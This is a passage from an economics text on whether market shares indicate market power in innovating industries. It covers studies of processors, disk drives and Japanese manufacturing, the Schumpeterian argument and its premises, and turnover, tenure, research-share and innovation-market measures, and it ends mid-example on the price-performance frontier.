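In processors, the old products had the opposite effect. Goettler and Gordon studied the industry over the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD made about 95% of sales and processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. They built a model in which firms choose prices and research spending while buyers decide when to upgrade, and fitted it to data on prices, quality, market shares and innovation. They then ran the model as if AMD had never existed.

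Without AMD, the quality of the best processor would have improved 4.2% faster, but Intel would have charged about 50% more and buyers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year. Average research spending in the industry would have been $1,672 million a quarter with Intel alone, compared with $830 million with both firms, so about twice the spending would have produced only slightly faster progress.

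A monopolist innovates faster in this model because processors are durable. In 2004, 82% of personal computer purchases were replacements. Intel earns nothing more from a chip it has already sold, and the chip's owner won't buy another until there is something clearly better. In the earlier example, the incumbent could keep earning 10 without innovating. If its customers already owned the old product and its profit would otherwise fall to 4, a new product that earned 12 would raise its profit by 8 instead of 2, even without a rival.

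Disk drives were also durable, but the buyers in Igami's model are computer makers, who needed new drives every year for the computers they built. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling the old kind for as long as computer makers wanted it. The relevant difference between the two industries is whether an incumbent that does nothing keeps making sales.

Goettler and Gordon's result also depends on market conditions. A lone Intel would have innovated more slowly than the two firms together if enough first-time buyers had been entering the market, or if buyers had cared much more about quality and less about price. Removing AMD reduces buyers' gains from the market by a larger share over the 48 quarters of the data than over the 300 quarters of the simulation, because faster innovation takes time to build up. So the study is evidence that a single seller can innovate quickly, but not that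 buyers would prefer having only one.

### Followers that catch up and followers that give up

Intel led for most of these years. AMD narrowed the gap with its K6 processor in 1997, but did not catch up until sales of its Athlon rose sharply in mid-2000. Intel's quality advantage was more closely correlated with its average price (0.66) than with its market share (0.39). This fits the earlier examples in which a leader uses part of a bigger quality gap to raise its price instead of its share.

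To see what keeps a follower competing, Goettler and Gordon simulated two firms that were both as good at research as Intel. With spillovers of the size they estimated for the industry, the firms took turns leading and were usually level or one step (about 20% in quality) apart. Without spillovers, the firms competed hard at first, but once one fell seven steps behind, it stopped research completely, and the leader then slowed its own.

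These simulations fit the theory of repeated races quite well. Being the leader was worth about $75 billion more than being the follower when there were spillovers, and over $300 billion more when there were none, although the difference in profits at any one time was similar. A firm that expects to regain the lead has less reason to compete hard for it now. In the market without spillovers, research was intense and the gap was narrow in the early years, just before one firm gave up. An observer who saw only those years might conclude that either firm could still take the lead.

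An intermediate level of spillovers produced the fastest progress. At 40% of the estimated level, the two firms together innovated about 11% faster than a monopolist, because the leader kept most of the benefit of its work and the follower could still catch up. With the full estimated spillovers, or with none, the monopolist innovated faster.

The same study offers some support for Vickers's point about fierce competition. As Goettler and Gordon made the two firms' processors closer substitutes, both firms did more research, but only up to a threshold. Beyond it, buyers were so ready to choose the better processor that firms of similar quality could not both survive, and the follower eventually gave up.

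The disk-drive industry shows that a market can be open to challengers in one period and much less so in another. Igami and Uetake (2016), who studied the industry from 1996 to 2015, report that about a dozen global manufacturers consolidated into three. If the firms had been of equal size, the HHI would have risen from 833 to 3,333. The earlier turnover of firms would have been a poor predictor of how many would still be competing twenty years later.

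### How long a lead would last by chance

None of these studies defines how long a lead must last to count as long. Sutton observes that if a typical leader stays in first place for 20 years, one economist may take this as proof that leads last and another as proof that they don't. He therefore compares actual leads with those that would occur by chance.

Leads that arise by chance last longer than most people expect. Suppose a leader is 3 percentage points ahead of its nearest rival, and each year the toss of a fair coin moves the gap by one point in either direction. Although neither firm is better than the other, the rival has only a 23% chance of getting ahead at any time in the next ten years, and a 38% chance in the next twenty.

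Sutton collected yearly market shares for 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1999. Japan was suitable because it had few mergers, which can change the ranking without any firm winning over a buyer. Only one merger between leading firms occurred in these industries during the period. For each industry, Sutton used the year-to-year changes in share to predict how often the second-largest firm would pass the leader if the gap between their shares moved at random.

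In Sutton's main comparison, 14.7 overtakings would be expected by chance within 15 years, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9. The actual number was 11, so about a quarter of leaders lost their place to that rival. Since 11 is within the range, luck could explain the difference. When Sutton repeated the exercise from other starting dates, the actual numbers again tended to be below the prediction, and they fell outside the range for two of the four starting dates he used.

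He also looked at 18 industries in which the two firms had already changed places once. He split the years after that change in half. In 9 of the 18 industries, the firms would be expected by chance to change places again during the second half. They did so in 5, and a result that low would occur by luck only about 5% of the time.

In the published version, Sutton (2007) concludes that leadership lasts longer than the benchmark predicts in at least some industries. This is modest evidence that being ahead helps a firm to stay ahead. The 45 industries studied include some, such as sugar and pencils, where better performance can hardly have been the main way to win buyers. An average over all of them may hide opposite tendencies in the industries where performance was the main way to win buyers.

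Individual histories suggest that innovation affects market shares differently from one industry to another. As cash registers changed from electromagnetic machines to electronic ones and then to computer networks, market shares swung widely because one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but their shares barely moved because rivals quickly copied anything that sold well. In colour film, where technology was also changing fast, the leader took share from its nearest rival for a time, and then shares hardly changed for 15 years.

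Copying kept the ranking stable in margarine, while spillovers caused the leader to be overtaken in Goettler and Gordon's simulations. The outcomes probably differ because the followers gain different things. A margarine maker that copies a successful variety keeps the buyers it was about to lose, so market shares stay the same. In the processor model, spillovers make the follower's own research more likely to succeed, so it can catch up with the leader and then pass it.

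In these studies, rapid product change accompanied both stable and unstable market shares, so it doesn't by itself make a lead short. The studies differ on which firms benefit. In disk drives, entrants moved to new technology faster than incumbents. In Japanese photocopiers, an innovative firm that ranked third in 1974 gradually caught up with the leader, and the two then shared first place for 15 years. In pocket calculators, the top two firms both stepped up their research and gained share, while the smaller firms declined.

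Sutton doubts that anyone could have predicted these differences from what was visible in 1974, because they depended partly on what firms believed about their rivals. His best example is beer, where technical performance played little part. In the late 1970s, Japanese brewers competed to launch new bottles and cans, and market shares stayed stable. In the 1980s Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, apparently because they did not expect it to matter much, and Asahi rose to second place.

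## The argument that high shares do not show market power in innovating industries

Nobody could have predicted from the market shares of the late 1970s that Asahi would overtake two larger brewers. Cases like this suggest that shares are a poor guide to the future. Some economists go much further and argue that even a very large share is no sign of market power where firms compete by innovating. Katz and Shelanski call this group the Schumpeterian School. Its members usually speak of dynamic competition, meaning rivalry over time through new products and processes, as opposed to rivalry on price and output with existing products.

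Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals compete mainly by innovating.
2. A rival can displace the leader at short notice.
3. That threat disciplines the leader now.
4. High margins are the reward that pays for innovation.
5. So a firm's current share is little evidence of its market power, and intervening because of it does harm.

Evans and Schmalensee come closest to this form of the argument, though no single work sets it out in exactly this way. Sidak and Teece (2009), in *Dynamic Competition in Antitrust Law*, reach a similar conclusion but deny that innovation depends on high shares. Teece (2024), in *Understanding Dynamic Competition*, applies the argument to the large technology companies.

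Some proponents of this argument have worked for firms that stand to gain from it. Evans and Schmalensee disclose that Microsoft supported their research, that both advised the company in the US government's case against it, and that Schmalensee testified on its behalf. Sidak and Teece have each chaired an economic consultancy. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Qualcomm were funding an institute at George Mason University that taught judges and regulators a hands-off approach to antitrust. Among the critics, Jonathan Baker had run the economics bureau of the Federal Trade Commission, and Carl Shapiro had been chief economist in the Justice Department's antitrust division. These affiliations are reasons to check the evidence on each premise, but they don't make any premise false.

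### Whether rivals compete mainly by innovating

Much of the evidence for this premise is about research spending. Evans and Schmalensee report that 38 of the 100 most valuable US firms spent at least 5% of their revenue on research in 1999, compared with nine in 1970. Teece puts the share of revenue spent on research in 2023 at 28.5% for Meta, about 15% for Amazon and Alphabet, 12% for Microsoft and 8% for Apple. He thinks spending on this scale is hard to reconcile with a lack of competition.

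A firm can spend heavily on research even when no rival forces it to, as Intel did in Goettler and Gordon's simulation of a market without AMD. Teece accepts that monopolists do research, but says that in most models they do it to cut costs and not to open up new markets. In the simulation, however, Intel did research to improve its product.

The rival projects themselves would be better evidence, and the school is right that market shares can miss them. By 1990, Microsoft's MS-DOS had been the leading operating system for personal computers for almost a decade. According to Evans and Schmalensee, Microsoft was nevertheless competing with IBM to supply its replacement, and analysts disagreed about which company would win. Sales figures for that year would not have shown this contest or the doubt about its outcome.

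The threat to a leading firm may even come from outside the relevant market. Wang sold dedicated word-processing machines in the early 1980s, and its main threat was the personal computer. Sidak and Teece suggest that the usual test for defining a market might have put steam, electric and petrol cars in separate markets in about 1910, although they were already competing fiercely. The leading maker of each type could then have had a high share of its market shortly before petrol cars displaced the other two.

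### Whether a rival can displace the leader at short notice

When a product depends mainly on skill rather than factories, a rival can start from almost nothing. Evans and Schmalensee give the example of Linux, an operating system that a graduate student began as a hobby and volunteers developed. By about 2000, it accounted for 24% of new server installations. Teece attributes part of Meta's fall in market value in 2022 to competition from TikTok, and the rest to privacy changes that Apple made to its phones.

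Anyone can collect examples of fallen leaders, so a fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Evans and Schmalensee provide one. They listed the leading firms in twelve high-technology markets around the turn of the century, with shares from 50% to 98%. They wanted to show that a test based on shares would find market power almost everywhere in these industries, although past leaders had often proved fragile.

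Several of the leaders on the list did fall. Palm had 66% of the market for handheld organisers, which smartphones later replaced. AOL had half of US dial-up internet access, which gave way to broadband. Sun had 66% of US workstations, and Oracle bought it in 2010. Pfizer had 98% of Alzheimer's drugs but lost that share after its patent ended. Microsoft's 94% of operating systems for personal computers looked most like lasting market power, and Windows still runs most personal computers a quarter of a century later. The list shows that a firm with a very high share may keep its lead or lose it, but twelve markets, for products as different as routers and antibiotics, are too few to show how long a lead typically lasts.

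"Short notice" also needs to be defined as a length of time. WordPerfect led for six years, which may be brief in the history of an industry but is long for someone who has to buy a word processor. Most of the leaders in Sutton's Japanese data stayed ahead of their nearest rival for much longer, although many of his industries had little innovation.

Evans and Schmalensee accept that leaders are not always vulnerable. They point out that the US car industry went from rapid innovation in 1910 to comparative stability by 1950. To judge whether a leader is vulnerable, they would ask whether several firms are investing heavily to take or keep the lead, and whether informed observers doubt who will win. They would not expect effective competition if the leader owned all the patents needed for a radical innovation. Anyone using the argument therefore has to show that leaders are vulnerable in the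 particular industry, and past overtaking is only part of the evidence.

### Whether the threat disciplines the leader now

The argument that high shares do not show market power in innovating industries depends most on the premise that the prospect of being overtaken keeps the leader's price down. This premise fails in the quality-ladder model, where the leader's price doesn't depend on how soon a rival will overtake it. A real leader might still hold its price down if that helped it stay ahead for longer.

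Suppose a leader can earn 10 a year at its full price or 7 if it holds back, and values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. The value of its lead is then:

value of the lead = yearly profit / [1 − 0.9 × (1 − yearly chance of losing the lead)]

If the chance of losing the lead is 40% a year, the lead is worth 21.7 at the full price. If the price does not affect that chance, holding the price down reduces the value to 15.2. Holding it down is more profitable only if it lowers the chance to below about 25%.

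A lower price might achieve that where users attract other users. But the school is most concerned with the threat from drastic innovations, and a leader's price does very little to prevent them because their owners can ignore the old product. A more convincing threat in the second premise may therefore give the leader less reason to keep its price down.

In 1982 William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out conditions under which the threat of entry alone would keep price down to cost. Entrants must be able to undercut the leader, sell for a while and then leave without losing their investment. A firm that has spent years on research can't get that money back when it leaves, so these conditions fit innovating industries badly.

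Katz and Shelanski say that potential competition may do more to make a leader innovate than to make it lower its current price, and that even a rival's failed project can help buyers by prompting others to innovate. A defender of the premise can therefore reply that the threat makes the leader improve quality instead of cutting its price. But this supports only a weaker premise, in which the leader keeps improving its product and still charges as much as it can.

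Teece tests for market power by asking whether a leader could keep its position without innovating. This is a sensible question, but nobody can observe the answer when the leader does innovate. If AMD had not existed, Intel could have kept its position without innovating, but it would still have innovated to sell upgrades. Teece's signs of monopoly include a high share without innovation, stagnant sales and an "easy life". Intel might have shown none of them, even though its prices would have been higher without AMD.

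He also quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said his company was obsessed with customers, not competitors. If so, Amazon may serve its customers well, but fear of being overtaken is not the main reason.

### Whether high margins pay for innovation

A firm would never start a research project if it expected to sell the resulting product at marginal cost. Evans and Schmalensee compare the successful firms in these industries to lottery winners. Suppose ten firms each spend 10 on research, and the one that succeeds earns 110. The winner gets back eleven times what it spent, but the ten firms together spend 100 to earn 110, a return of only 10%. If an authority took half the prize, they would spend 100 to earn 55, and most of them would stay out of the next race.

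The winner's accounts would look the same if only three firms had taken part. Together, those three would have spent 30 to earn 110, so half the prize would have more than covered their spending. We can't tell whether a high margin is a necessary reward without also knowing what the losers spent.

If a race to innovate is profitable, Evans and Schmalensee would expect more firms to join until the average return was no better than elsewhere. That is reasonable where anyone can join, but not if patents or very high startup costs keep others out. Teece proposes testing whether buyers pay more than is needed to induce the investment behind the products they want. This is the right comparison in principle, but he admits it would be complicated to apply.

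Sidak and Teece argue that a firm does not need a high share to pay for research. Investors can finance a promising project, and a company with many products can pay for research in one market with profits from another. An innovator can also earn a return from patents, from know-how that is hard to copy, or from owning something buyers need alongside the new product. Sidak and Teece also argue that a high share may discourage innovation through the replacement effect.

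Fifteen years later, Teece writes that profits and cash flow help fund research. The two positions are compatible, because a firm can be profitable with a small share. But if innovation depends on profits rather than high shares, an authority could reduce a leader's share without necessarily slowing innovation.

Sidak and Teece give a different reason not to treat high shares as evidence of market power. They cite work by the economist Giovanni Dosi and his colleagues, in which markets tend to become more concentrated when the best firms succeed quickly and the others are quickly driven out. A high share may therefore be a sign that competition has worked well. This explains well how a firm might come to lead a market, but not what it will charge once it does.

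Shapiro argued in 2012 that three things encourage innovation. The first is contestability, meaning that firms can win or protect profitable sales by offering buyers more. The second is appropriability, a firm's ability to keep some of the gains from its innovation. The third is synergies, which arise when firms combine assets that are more useful together.

The premise about margins covers only appropriability. A leader whose sales are safe earns its high margin whether it innovates or not, so the margin isn't a reward for innovating. In the earlier example, an incumbent with no challenger earns 10 from its old product and would earn 12 from a new one. If both figures rose by 5, its margins would be higher, but it would still gain only 2 by innovating. Synergies are more relevant to mergers. Katz and Shelanski point out that a merger may make two firms better able to innovate but remove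 the rivalry that made them want to.

### The inverted U

If firms need some margin to pay for innovation but become complacent when their margins are too safe, innovation should be highest at a moderate level of competition. A graph of innovation against competition would then look like an upside-down U. F. M. Scherer found this pattern in the 1960s. According to Katz and Shelanski, innovation in his study peaked where the four largest firms had about half the market, but later work raised serious doubts about the result.

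The best-known modern version is a study that Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt published in 2005. They followed 311 firms listed on the London stock exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average Lerner index, which they estimated from operating profits after subtracting the cost of capital. They avoided market shares because many of the firms sold abroad, which made their markets hard to define.

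As competition increased, innovation in these industries first rose and then fell, peaking where margins averaged roughly 5%. To check that competition was affecting innovation and not the reverse, Aghion and his colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, and explained the pattern by the distance between rivals. When two firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with low profits, so each has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that has fallen behind has less to gain by catching up, because it would then face that same competition. As competition intensifies, level firms innovate faster and so spend less time level. More industries then have a leader and a follower with little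 reason to innovate, and innovation slows.

The result has not held up consistently. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis for listed US manufacturers in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. Juan Correa reanalysed the British data in 2012 and found a break in the early 1980s, with a positive relationship before it and no clear one afterwards. In a 2006 survey, Gilbert found no general answer in theory or evidence to how competition affects innovation, partly because the effect depends on how well innovators can exclude imitators.

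Innovation also changes the structure of markets. Katz and Shelanski cite a study of British industries in which the prospect of higher profits in concentrated markets encouraged innovation, which then made those markets less concentrated. This fits the school's view quite well. But the evidence as a whole doesn't support a general rule that high margins promote innovation. The inverted U is a finding about average margins in broad industries, so it can't be used to work out the best share for a leading firm.

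### Whether intervention does harm

Evans and Schmalensee's boldest proposal is to give a firm accused of predation a complete defence if it can show that the winner in its market takes everything. Predation means accepting losses to drive out a rival and then raising prices. They argue that any firm in such a market would be willing to spend up to the full value of winning, whether or not it wanted to harm its rival, so its spending is no guide to its intentions. They point out that Netscape itself gave its browser away in the hope of becoming dominant and earning money later.

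The defence would not cover other charges. Evans and Schmalensee accept that an incumbent could tilt the race unfairly, for example by signing up every distributor in advance. In Segal and Whinston's model, such exclusion can reduce the reward for innovation even though it makes leading more profitable. A successful entrant must compete with the old leader for a period before becoming the leader itself, and exclusion lowers its profits during that period.

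Suppose exclusive contracts take 1 from an entrant in its first year and give 1 to the leader it is attacking. A firm that innovates loses 1 immediately. It gets 1 back only in the year when somebody attacks its own lead. If the chance of an attack is 25% a year, and firms again value each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, that later gain is worth:

(0.9 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.69

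The prize for innovating falls by 0.31, even though the contracts favour leaders and every successful innovator becomes one. If the contracts also raised the leader's profit by more than about 0.15 in each year without an attack, the prize would rise instead. So exclusion can encourage innovation, but anyone who defends it on this ground has to show that the later profits outweigh the early losses.

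The school replies that authorities make mistakes, and that these do harm when they discourage innovation. Sidak and Teece cite a review by Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston that found little evidence that past antitrust cases directly benefited consumers, but this doesn't prove that the cases did harm. Katz and Shelanski find little support for the claim that blocking apparently anticompetitive conduct necessarily deters innovation. They are equally doubtful that concentration slows innovation as a general rule, though they accept a moderate presumption of harm when a merger creates a monopoly.

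Baker argued in 2007 that authorities don't need a general rule because they can choose cases in which a practice suppresses rivalry between innovators and stopping it would only slightly reduce the reward for success. This answers the objection to intervention in general, but it assumes that authorities can recognise such cases.

### Noisy, biased or useless

The school's conclusion could mean that shares are a noisy sign of market power, that they overstate it, or that authorities should ignore them, and each of these claims requires different premises.

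| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Shares are noisy | Rivals compete mainly by innovating |
| Shares overstate how long market power will last | Also, a rival can displace the leader at short notice |
| Shares overstate market power today | Also, the threat disciplines the leader now |
| Authorities should ignore shares | All four premises, and other evidence that leaves shares with nothing to add |

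There is a strong case that market share is a noisy sign of market power when firms compete on performance, because the same share can go with a small lead or a large one, and with a lead that lasts months or decades. Shares can still help identify firms that lack market power. Suppose 20 firms out of 100 have lasting market power, and that 18 of those 20 have high shares, as do 24 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 42 firms with high shares, or 43%, have lasting power, so most firms with high shares lack it. But only 2 of the 58 firms with low shares, or 3%, have it. Evans and Schmalensee accept in a note that a small share of a narrow market is reasonable evidence that a firm lacks market power.

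To show that shares are biased upward, one must show that their errors mostly overstate market power. Shares plausibly do overstate how long power lasts. Tzanaki (2023), in *Dynamic Challenges to Market Definition and Market Power Evaluation in Antitrust Cases*, warns that a rigid, short-term definition of the market may make market power look greater and more durable than it is. The claim that shares overstate power today is weaker, because it depends on the threat of being overtaken holding down the leader's price.

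Shares can also understate market power. In the earlier example where buyers' tastes varied, the better firm had only 58% of sales, but its margin was about 70% of its price. Shares may also leave out some future competitors. Katz and Shelanski describe a merger between two firms that are each about to launch a competing technology. Neither has any sales yet, so the merger doesn't change the HHI, although it may remove all the competition that buyers would have had. In such a case, taking innovation into account supports more intervention.

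The proposal to ignore shares needs the most support, because even a biased measure is useful to someone who knows roughly how large the bias is. Authorities should discard it only if they have something better. Teece treats both the HHI and the Lerner index as generally irrelevant to whether a firm has the kind of monopoly power that warrants action. Sidak and Teece would instead look at firms' capabilities, the skills and assets that let them develop new products. They admit that the tools for this may not be well developed, but think that applying the right idea imperfectly is still better than measuring the wrong thing precisely.

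Tzanaki, who is sympathetic to the school, says that authorities still need clear indicators for innovating industries, and that predictions about potential rivals could become naive or speculative. Until such indicators exist, an authority that ignored shares would have to investigate all 100 firms in the example to find the 20 with lasting power. If it started with the firms with high shares, it would investigate 42 and miss 2 of the 20.

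## Measures that record turnover and the capacity to innovate

Several measures could help an authority decide which of those 100 firms to investigate first. Some record how often firms have changed rank, and others record the resources rivals have to change rank in future.

### How much share moves between firms

Hymer and Pashigian (1962), in *Turnover of firms as a measure of market behavior*, proposed the simplest measure of turnover. Their instability index is the sum of the absolute changes in all firms' shares between two dates:

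I = Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(before)|

If three firms have shares of 70, 20 and 10%, and the first two swap shares over a year, the HHI is 5,400 in both years, but the instability index is 50 + 50 + 0 = 100 points. The index would be 0 if no share had changed and 200 if a newcomer had taken every sale from a monopolist. Since one firm's gain is another's loss, half the index is the net proportion of sales that moved between firms, which is 50% here.

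The index can show changes in market share that a count of new firms misses. In *Indices that capture creative destruction*, Mazzucato and Tancioni (2005) compare the early histories of the US car and personal computer industries. Carmakers entered fastest in the years when technology and market shares changed most. In personal computers, entry was fastest before the mid-1980s, while IBM still controlled the direction of innovation. Shares changed most in the 1990s, after Intel's chips, Microsoft's Windows and the web had ended that control. Two industries are too few to show that the index generally tracks radical innovation.

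The index can also be high when the leader is extending its lead. In a market with two firms, it is 40 whether the leader's share rises from 60% to 80% or falls from 80% to 60%. The index also depends on the time interval used, as the HHI does. If two firms take turns making all of a month's sales, the index is 200 from each month to the next but 0 from one January to the next.

Hymer and Pashigian recognized that instability can have several causes. Deutsch, in *Static versus dynamic measures of aggregate concentration*, quotes their warning that wild swings may only mean that the market definition is too narrow. Constant back-and-forth changes might mean that the firms can't sustain a collusive agreement, while a gradual shift in one direction is a different case.

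Shares can move even without rivalry. In *Competition and Market Share Variation*, Ogur (1978) models buyers who either stay with their old supplier from habit or pick one at random. For example, if 100 buyers each choose between two identical firms by tossing a coin every year, the instability index averages about 11 points. With 10,000 buyers, it averages about 1. An index of 11 is therefore weak evidence of competition in a market with a few large customers, but much better evidence in a market with thousands of small ones.

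Ogur tested this idea on the four largest firms in each of nine industries. Their shares varied more in more concentrated industries, which fits random switching better than it fits price competition. He warned that the sample was small and the model left out relevant variables. Kato and Honjo (2006), in *Market Share Instability and the Dynamics of Competition*, found the opposite in Japanese manufacturing, where leading firms' shares were steadier in highly concentrated industries.

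Stable market shares are just as ambiguous. Deutsch cites an argument that shares should be steady both where a few firms collude successfully and where competition is so strong that firms have no agreement to break.

### Ranks and other mobility statistics

Rank-shift measures record changes in firms' ranking instead of their market shares. Joskow suggested them in 1960, arguing that a change in which firms are the top four or eight sellers is a sign of working competition. One simple version adds up how many places each firm has moved. When the firms with 70% and 20% of the market swap, each moves one place, so the total is 2.

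The sum of firms' changes in rank is 2 if shares go from 41, 40 and 19% to 40, 41 and 19%, although only 1% of sales has moved between firms. The sum is 0 if two firms go from 80 and 20% to 51 and 49%, although the leader has lost almost all its advantage. Rank measures are therefore best used with the instability index, which is 2 points in the first case and 58 in the second.

John Cable's mobility index squares the changes in share before adding them, so one large change counts for more than several small ones. With shares as fractions, the swap between the firms with 70% and 20% gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Papadogonas and Droucopoulos (2006), in *Market Share Mobility in Greek Manufacturing Industry*, show how this relates to the HHI:

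M = ΔH + 2(H₀ − nρsₜs₀ − 1/n)

In the formula for the mobility index, H₀ is the starting HHI, ΔH is its change, n is the number of firms, s₀ and sₜ are the standard deviations of shares at the two dates, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of shares. The version Cable first published in 1997 had an error. Because the formula includes H₀ and ΔH, the index partly repeats information already in the HHI. Two Greek sectors had almost the same mobility, 0.085 and 0.084, although their average HHIs were 2,780 and 4,260.

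Papadogonas and Droucopoulos prefer to use the correlation by itself. It is 1 if no share changes and −0.21 after the swap. But it can stay high when the leader loses much of its share. If shares go from 90, 5 and 5% to 50, 30 and 20%, the leader loses 40 points, but the correlation is still 0.94.

Another approach tests whether a firm's share tends to return to its old level relative to the industry average. Lima and Resende (2020), in *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis*, explain that economists take a failure to find this tendency as a sign of rivalry. But too little data will produce the same result. Lima and Resende say the test usually needs at least 60 monthly observations, and few innovating markets keep the same products and boundaries for five years.

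### Leader tenure

Leader tenure is the time for which one product or one firm stays in first place. It has a simple relationship to the chance of displacement. If a leader has a constant chance h of losing its place each month, then:

expected tenure = 1/h months

If a leader has a 5% chance of losing the lead each month, its expected tenure is 20 months. Its chance of losing the lead within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so an estimate of tenure can also serve as an estimate of contestability. About half of such leads would end within 14 months, which is less than the average tenure because a few long leads raise the average.

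Lima and Resende describe a measure by Paul Geroski and Saadet Toker that estimates a firm's expected stay in the top five as one divided by its chance of leaving. If the chance is 10% a year, the expected stay is ten years. The measure would not record a firm's fall from first place to fourth, because the firm would still be in the top five.

An estimate of how long leaders stay ahead needs to include the current lead as well as those that have ended. Suppose a market has had leads of 4, 6 and 8 months, and the current leader has been ahead for 22 months. Leaders have been ahead for a total of 40 months and have lost their place three times, so a better estimate of the chance that a leader is overtaken in a given month is 3/40, and the expected tenure is about 13 months. The usual mistake is to average only the three completed leads, which gives 6 months.

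Even this estimate assumes that the chance of displacement is constant. Economists can avoid that assumption by plotting a survival curve, which shows the fraction of leads that last at least a given time. When a fraction of the leads still running end at a given duration, the curve falls by that fraction of its current height. In this example it falls from 1 to 3/4 at four months, 1/2 at six and 1/4 at eight. It stays flat after that because the current lead has not ended yet.

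In *The persistence of market leadership*, Kato and Honjo (2009) applied this kind of survival analysis to Japanese manufacturing from 1975 to 2004. They found that leaders kept their position for 20 years on average, counting from 1975. Some had presumably led before 1975, so their full tenure would be longer.

Checking which brand leads a market only infrequently makes leads look longer. *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (2013) followed leading brands over periods of 5 to 89 years. According to a summary by the ARF, an advertising research body, half of the leading brands lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and type of product, and those that lost it very rarely regained it. One of the study's two datasets recorded the leaders of 125 product categories in only seven of the years from 1921 to 2010. A brand that lost the lead and regained it between two of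 those seven years would seem to have led throughout.

### Margin times tenure

Tenure does not include what a leader earns while it is ahead. If we ignore the discounting of future profits, the earlier formula for the value of a lead simplifies to:

value of a lead = monthly profit × expected tenure = monthly profit / h

A leader that earns 1 a month and has a 2.5% chance of being displaced each month can expect to lead for 40 months, so its lead is worth 40. A leader that earns 8 a month and has a 20% chance can expect to lead for only 5 months, so its lead is also worth 40. The two firms would spend the same amount to win, although one market looks stagnant and the other turbulent.

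If sales are equal across these markets and each new leader earns as much as the last, buyers in the turbulent market pay eight times as much above cost every month. The value of a lead therefore measures the reward for winning rather than the cost to buyers. Assessing market power requires looking at the margin and the tenure separately.

### Shares of research, patents and scarce inputs

Turnover statistics describe the past, and the likelihood of another overtaking may have changed since. Stock prices might reflect what investors expect. Mazzucato and Tancioni divide the volatility of a firm's stock returns by the volatility of the whole market's. In cars and personal computers, this ratio was highest in the decades of radical innovation. But when they compared 34 industries, they found no consistent relationship between innovation and volatility. The measure is also available only for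 firms with listed shares.

A more direct method is to calculate shares and an HHI for the inputs firms use to innovate. Suppose one firm has 80% of sales and its rival 20%, but each does half the research. The HHI is 6,800 for sales and 5,000 for research, and the follower is better placed to catch up than one would infer from its sales. If the leader did 95% of the research, the HHI for research would be 9,050, and the follower's 20% share of sales would overstate the rivalry between them.

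Research spending measures effort, which can differ widely from results, as it did in Goettler and Gordon's simulation of Intel without AMD. Patents are closer to results, but a patent may cover something trivial, and a firm may keep its best work secret. Weighting patents by citations helps discount the trivial ones, but citations take years to accumulate.

Shares of a scarce input are more useful when nobody can innovate without it. For example, the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, in 2023. This figure measures Nvidia's share of sales, not how the chips are divided among AI developers. If Nvidia sold equal numbers to ten developers, each would have a tenth of its chips, but Nvidia's share would still be 90%. Both the supplier's share and the developers' shares matter,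 because a dominant supplier could later favour some customers.

### Counting independent research efforts

Some products have no sales yet, so there are no market shares to calculate. In 1995, the US antitrust agencies introduced the innovation market in their guidelines on licensing intellectual property. An innovation market consists of research aimed at particular new or improved products and any research that could substitute for it. The agencies would define one only if they could link the ability to do the research to the specialised assets or characteristics of specific firms. They would not normally challenge a licence in such a market if at least four other independent organisations had the means and incentive to do similar research.

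The European Commission used a related approach in 2017 when it reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. It found that only five companies worldwide developed pesticides all the way from discovering new ingredients to selling the product, and that the merger would have left four. The Commission also looked at overlaps in narrower areas of research and at the firms' shares of patents, weighted by citations.

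A simple formula shows why the number matters. If each of n efforts has an independent chance p of success, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each effort has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five efforts and 59% with four. Going from two efforts to one lowers the chance more, from 36% to 20%.

The formula is inaccurate if all the projects rely on the same idea, since they would then tend to fail together. It also assumes that each firm's effort does not depend on how many rivals it has. Finally, applying it requires knowing which efforts exist, and a count of firms developing operating systems in 1991 would probably have left out the student who was writing Linux.

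### The gap between first and second

In the quality-ladder model, the leader's price depends on its performance gap, so a direct measure of that gap is better evidence of the leader's current market power than its share of sales is. The gap is best measured in money, because a lead of five points on a technical test may be worth a lot to some buyers and nothing to others.

The gap can also be expressed in time. If a follower is three units behind and improving by one unit a month, it will reach the leader's present level in three months. This estimate is useful to a buyer who can wait, but the follower will still be behind if the leader has improved in the meantime.

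Where performance is hard to measure, the gap between market shares is a rough substitute. Sutton found that the variance of the yearly change in a firm's share rises in proportion to the share itself, so the square roots of shares vary by about the same amount for large and small firms. Lima and Resende recommend his way of scaling the gap:

scaled gap = (√s₁ − √s₂) / (√2 × σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in √s, the square root of a firm's market share. With shares of 36% and 25% and a σ of 0.02, the scaled gap is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.02√2), or about 3.5 times the gap's typical yearly change. If the gap moved at random, the second firm would have roughly a one-in-four chance of overtaking the first within ten years. A steadily narrowing gap is evidence of rivalry even if the leader never changes, but the formula doesn't account for what firms are doing to get ahead.

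### The price-performance frontier

A firm may compete strongly without having the best product by selling something nearly as good for much less. The price-performance frontier is the set of products that no other product beats on both price and quality. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) applied this frontier to AI models in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, and describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model with performance close to the best at about a tenth of the price. A ranking by performance alone would leave out the lower price, which was much of what made the release matter to buyers.

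Suppose four products are on sale:

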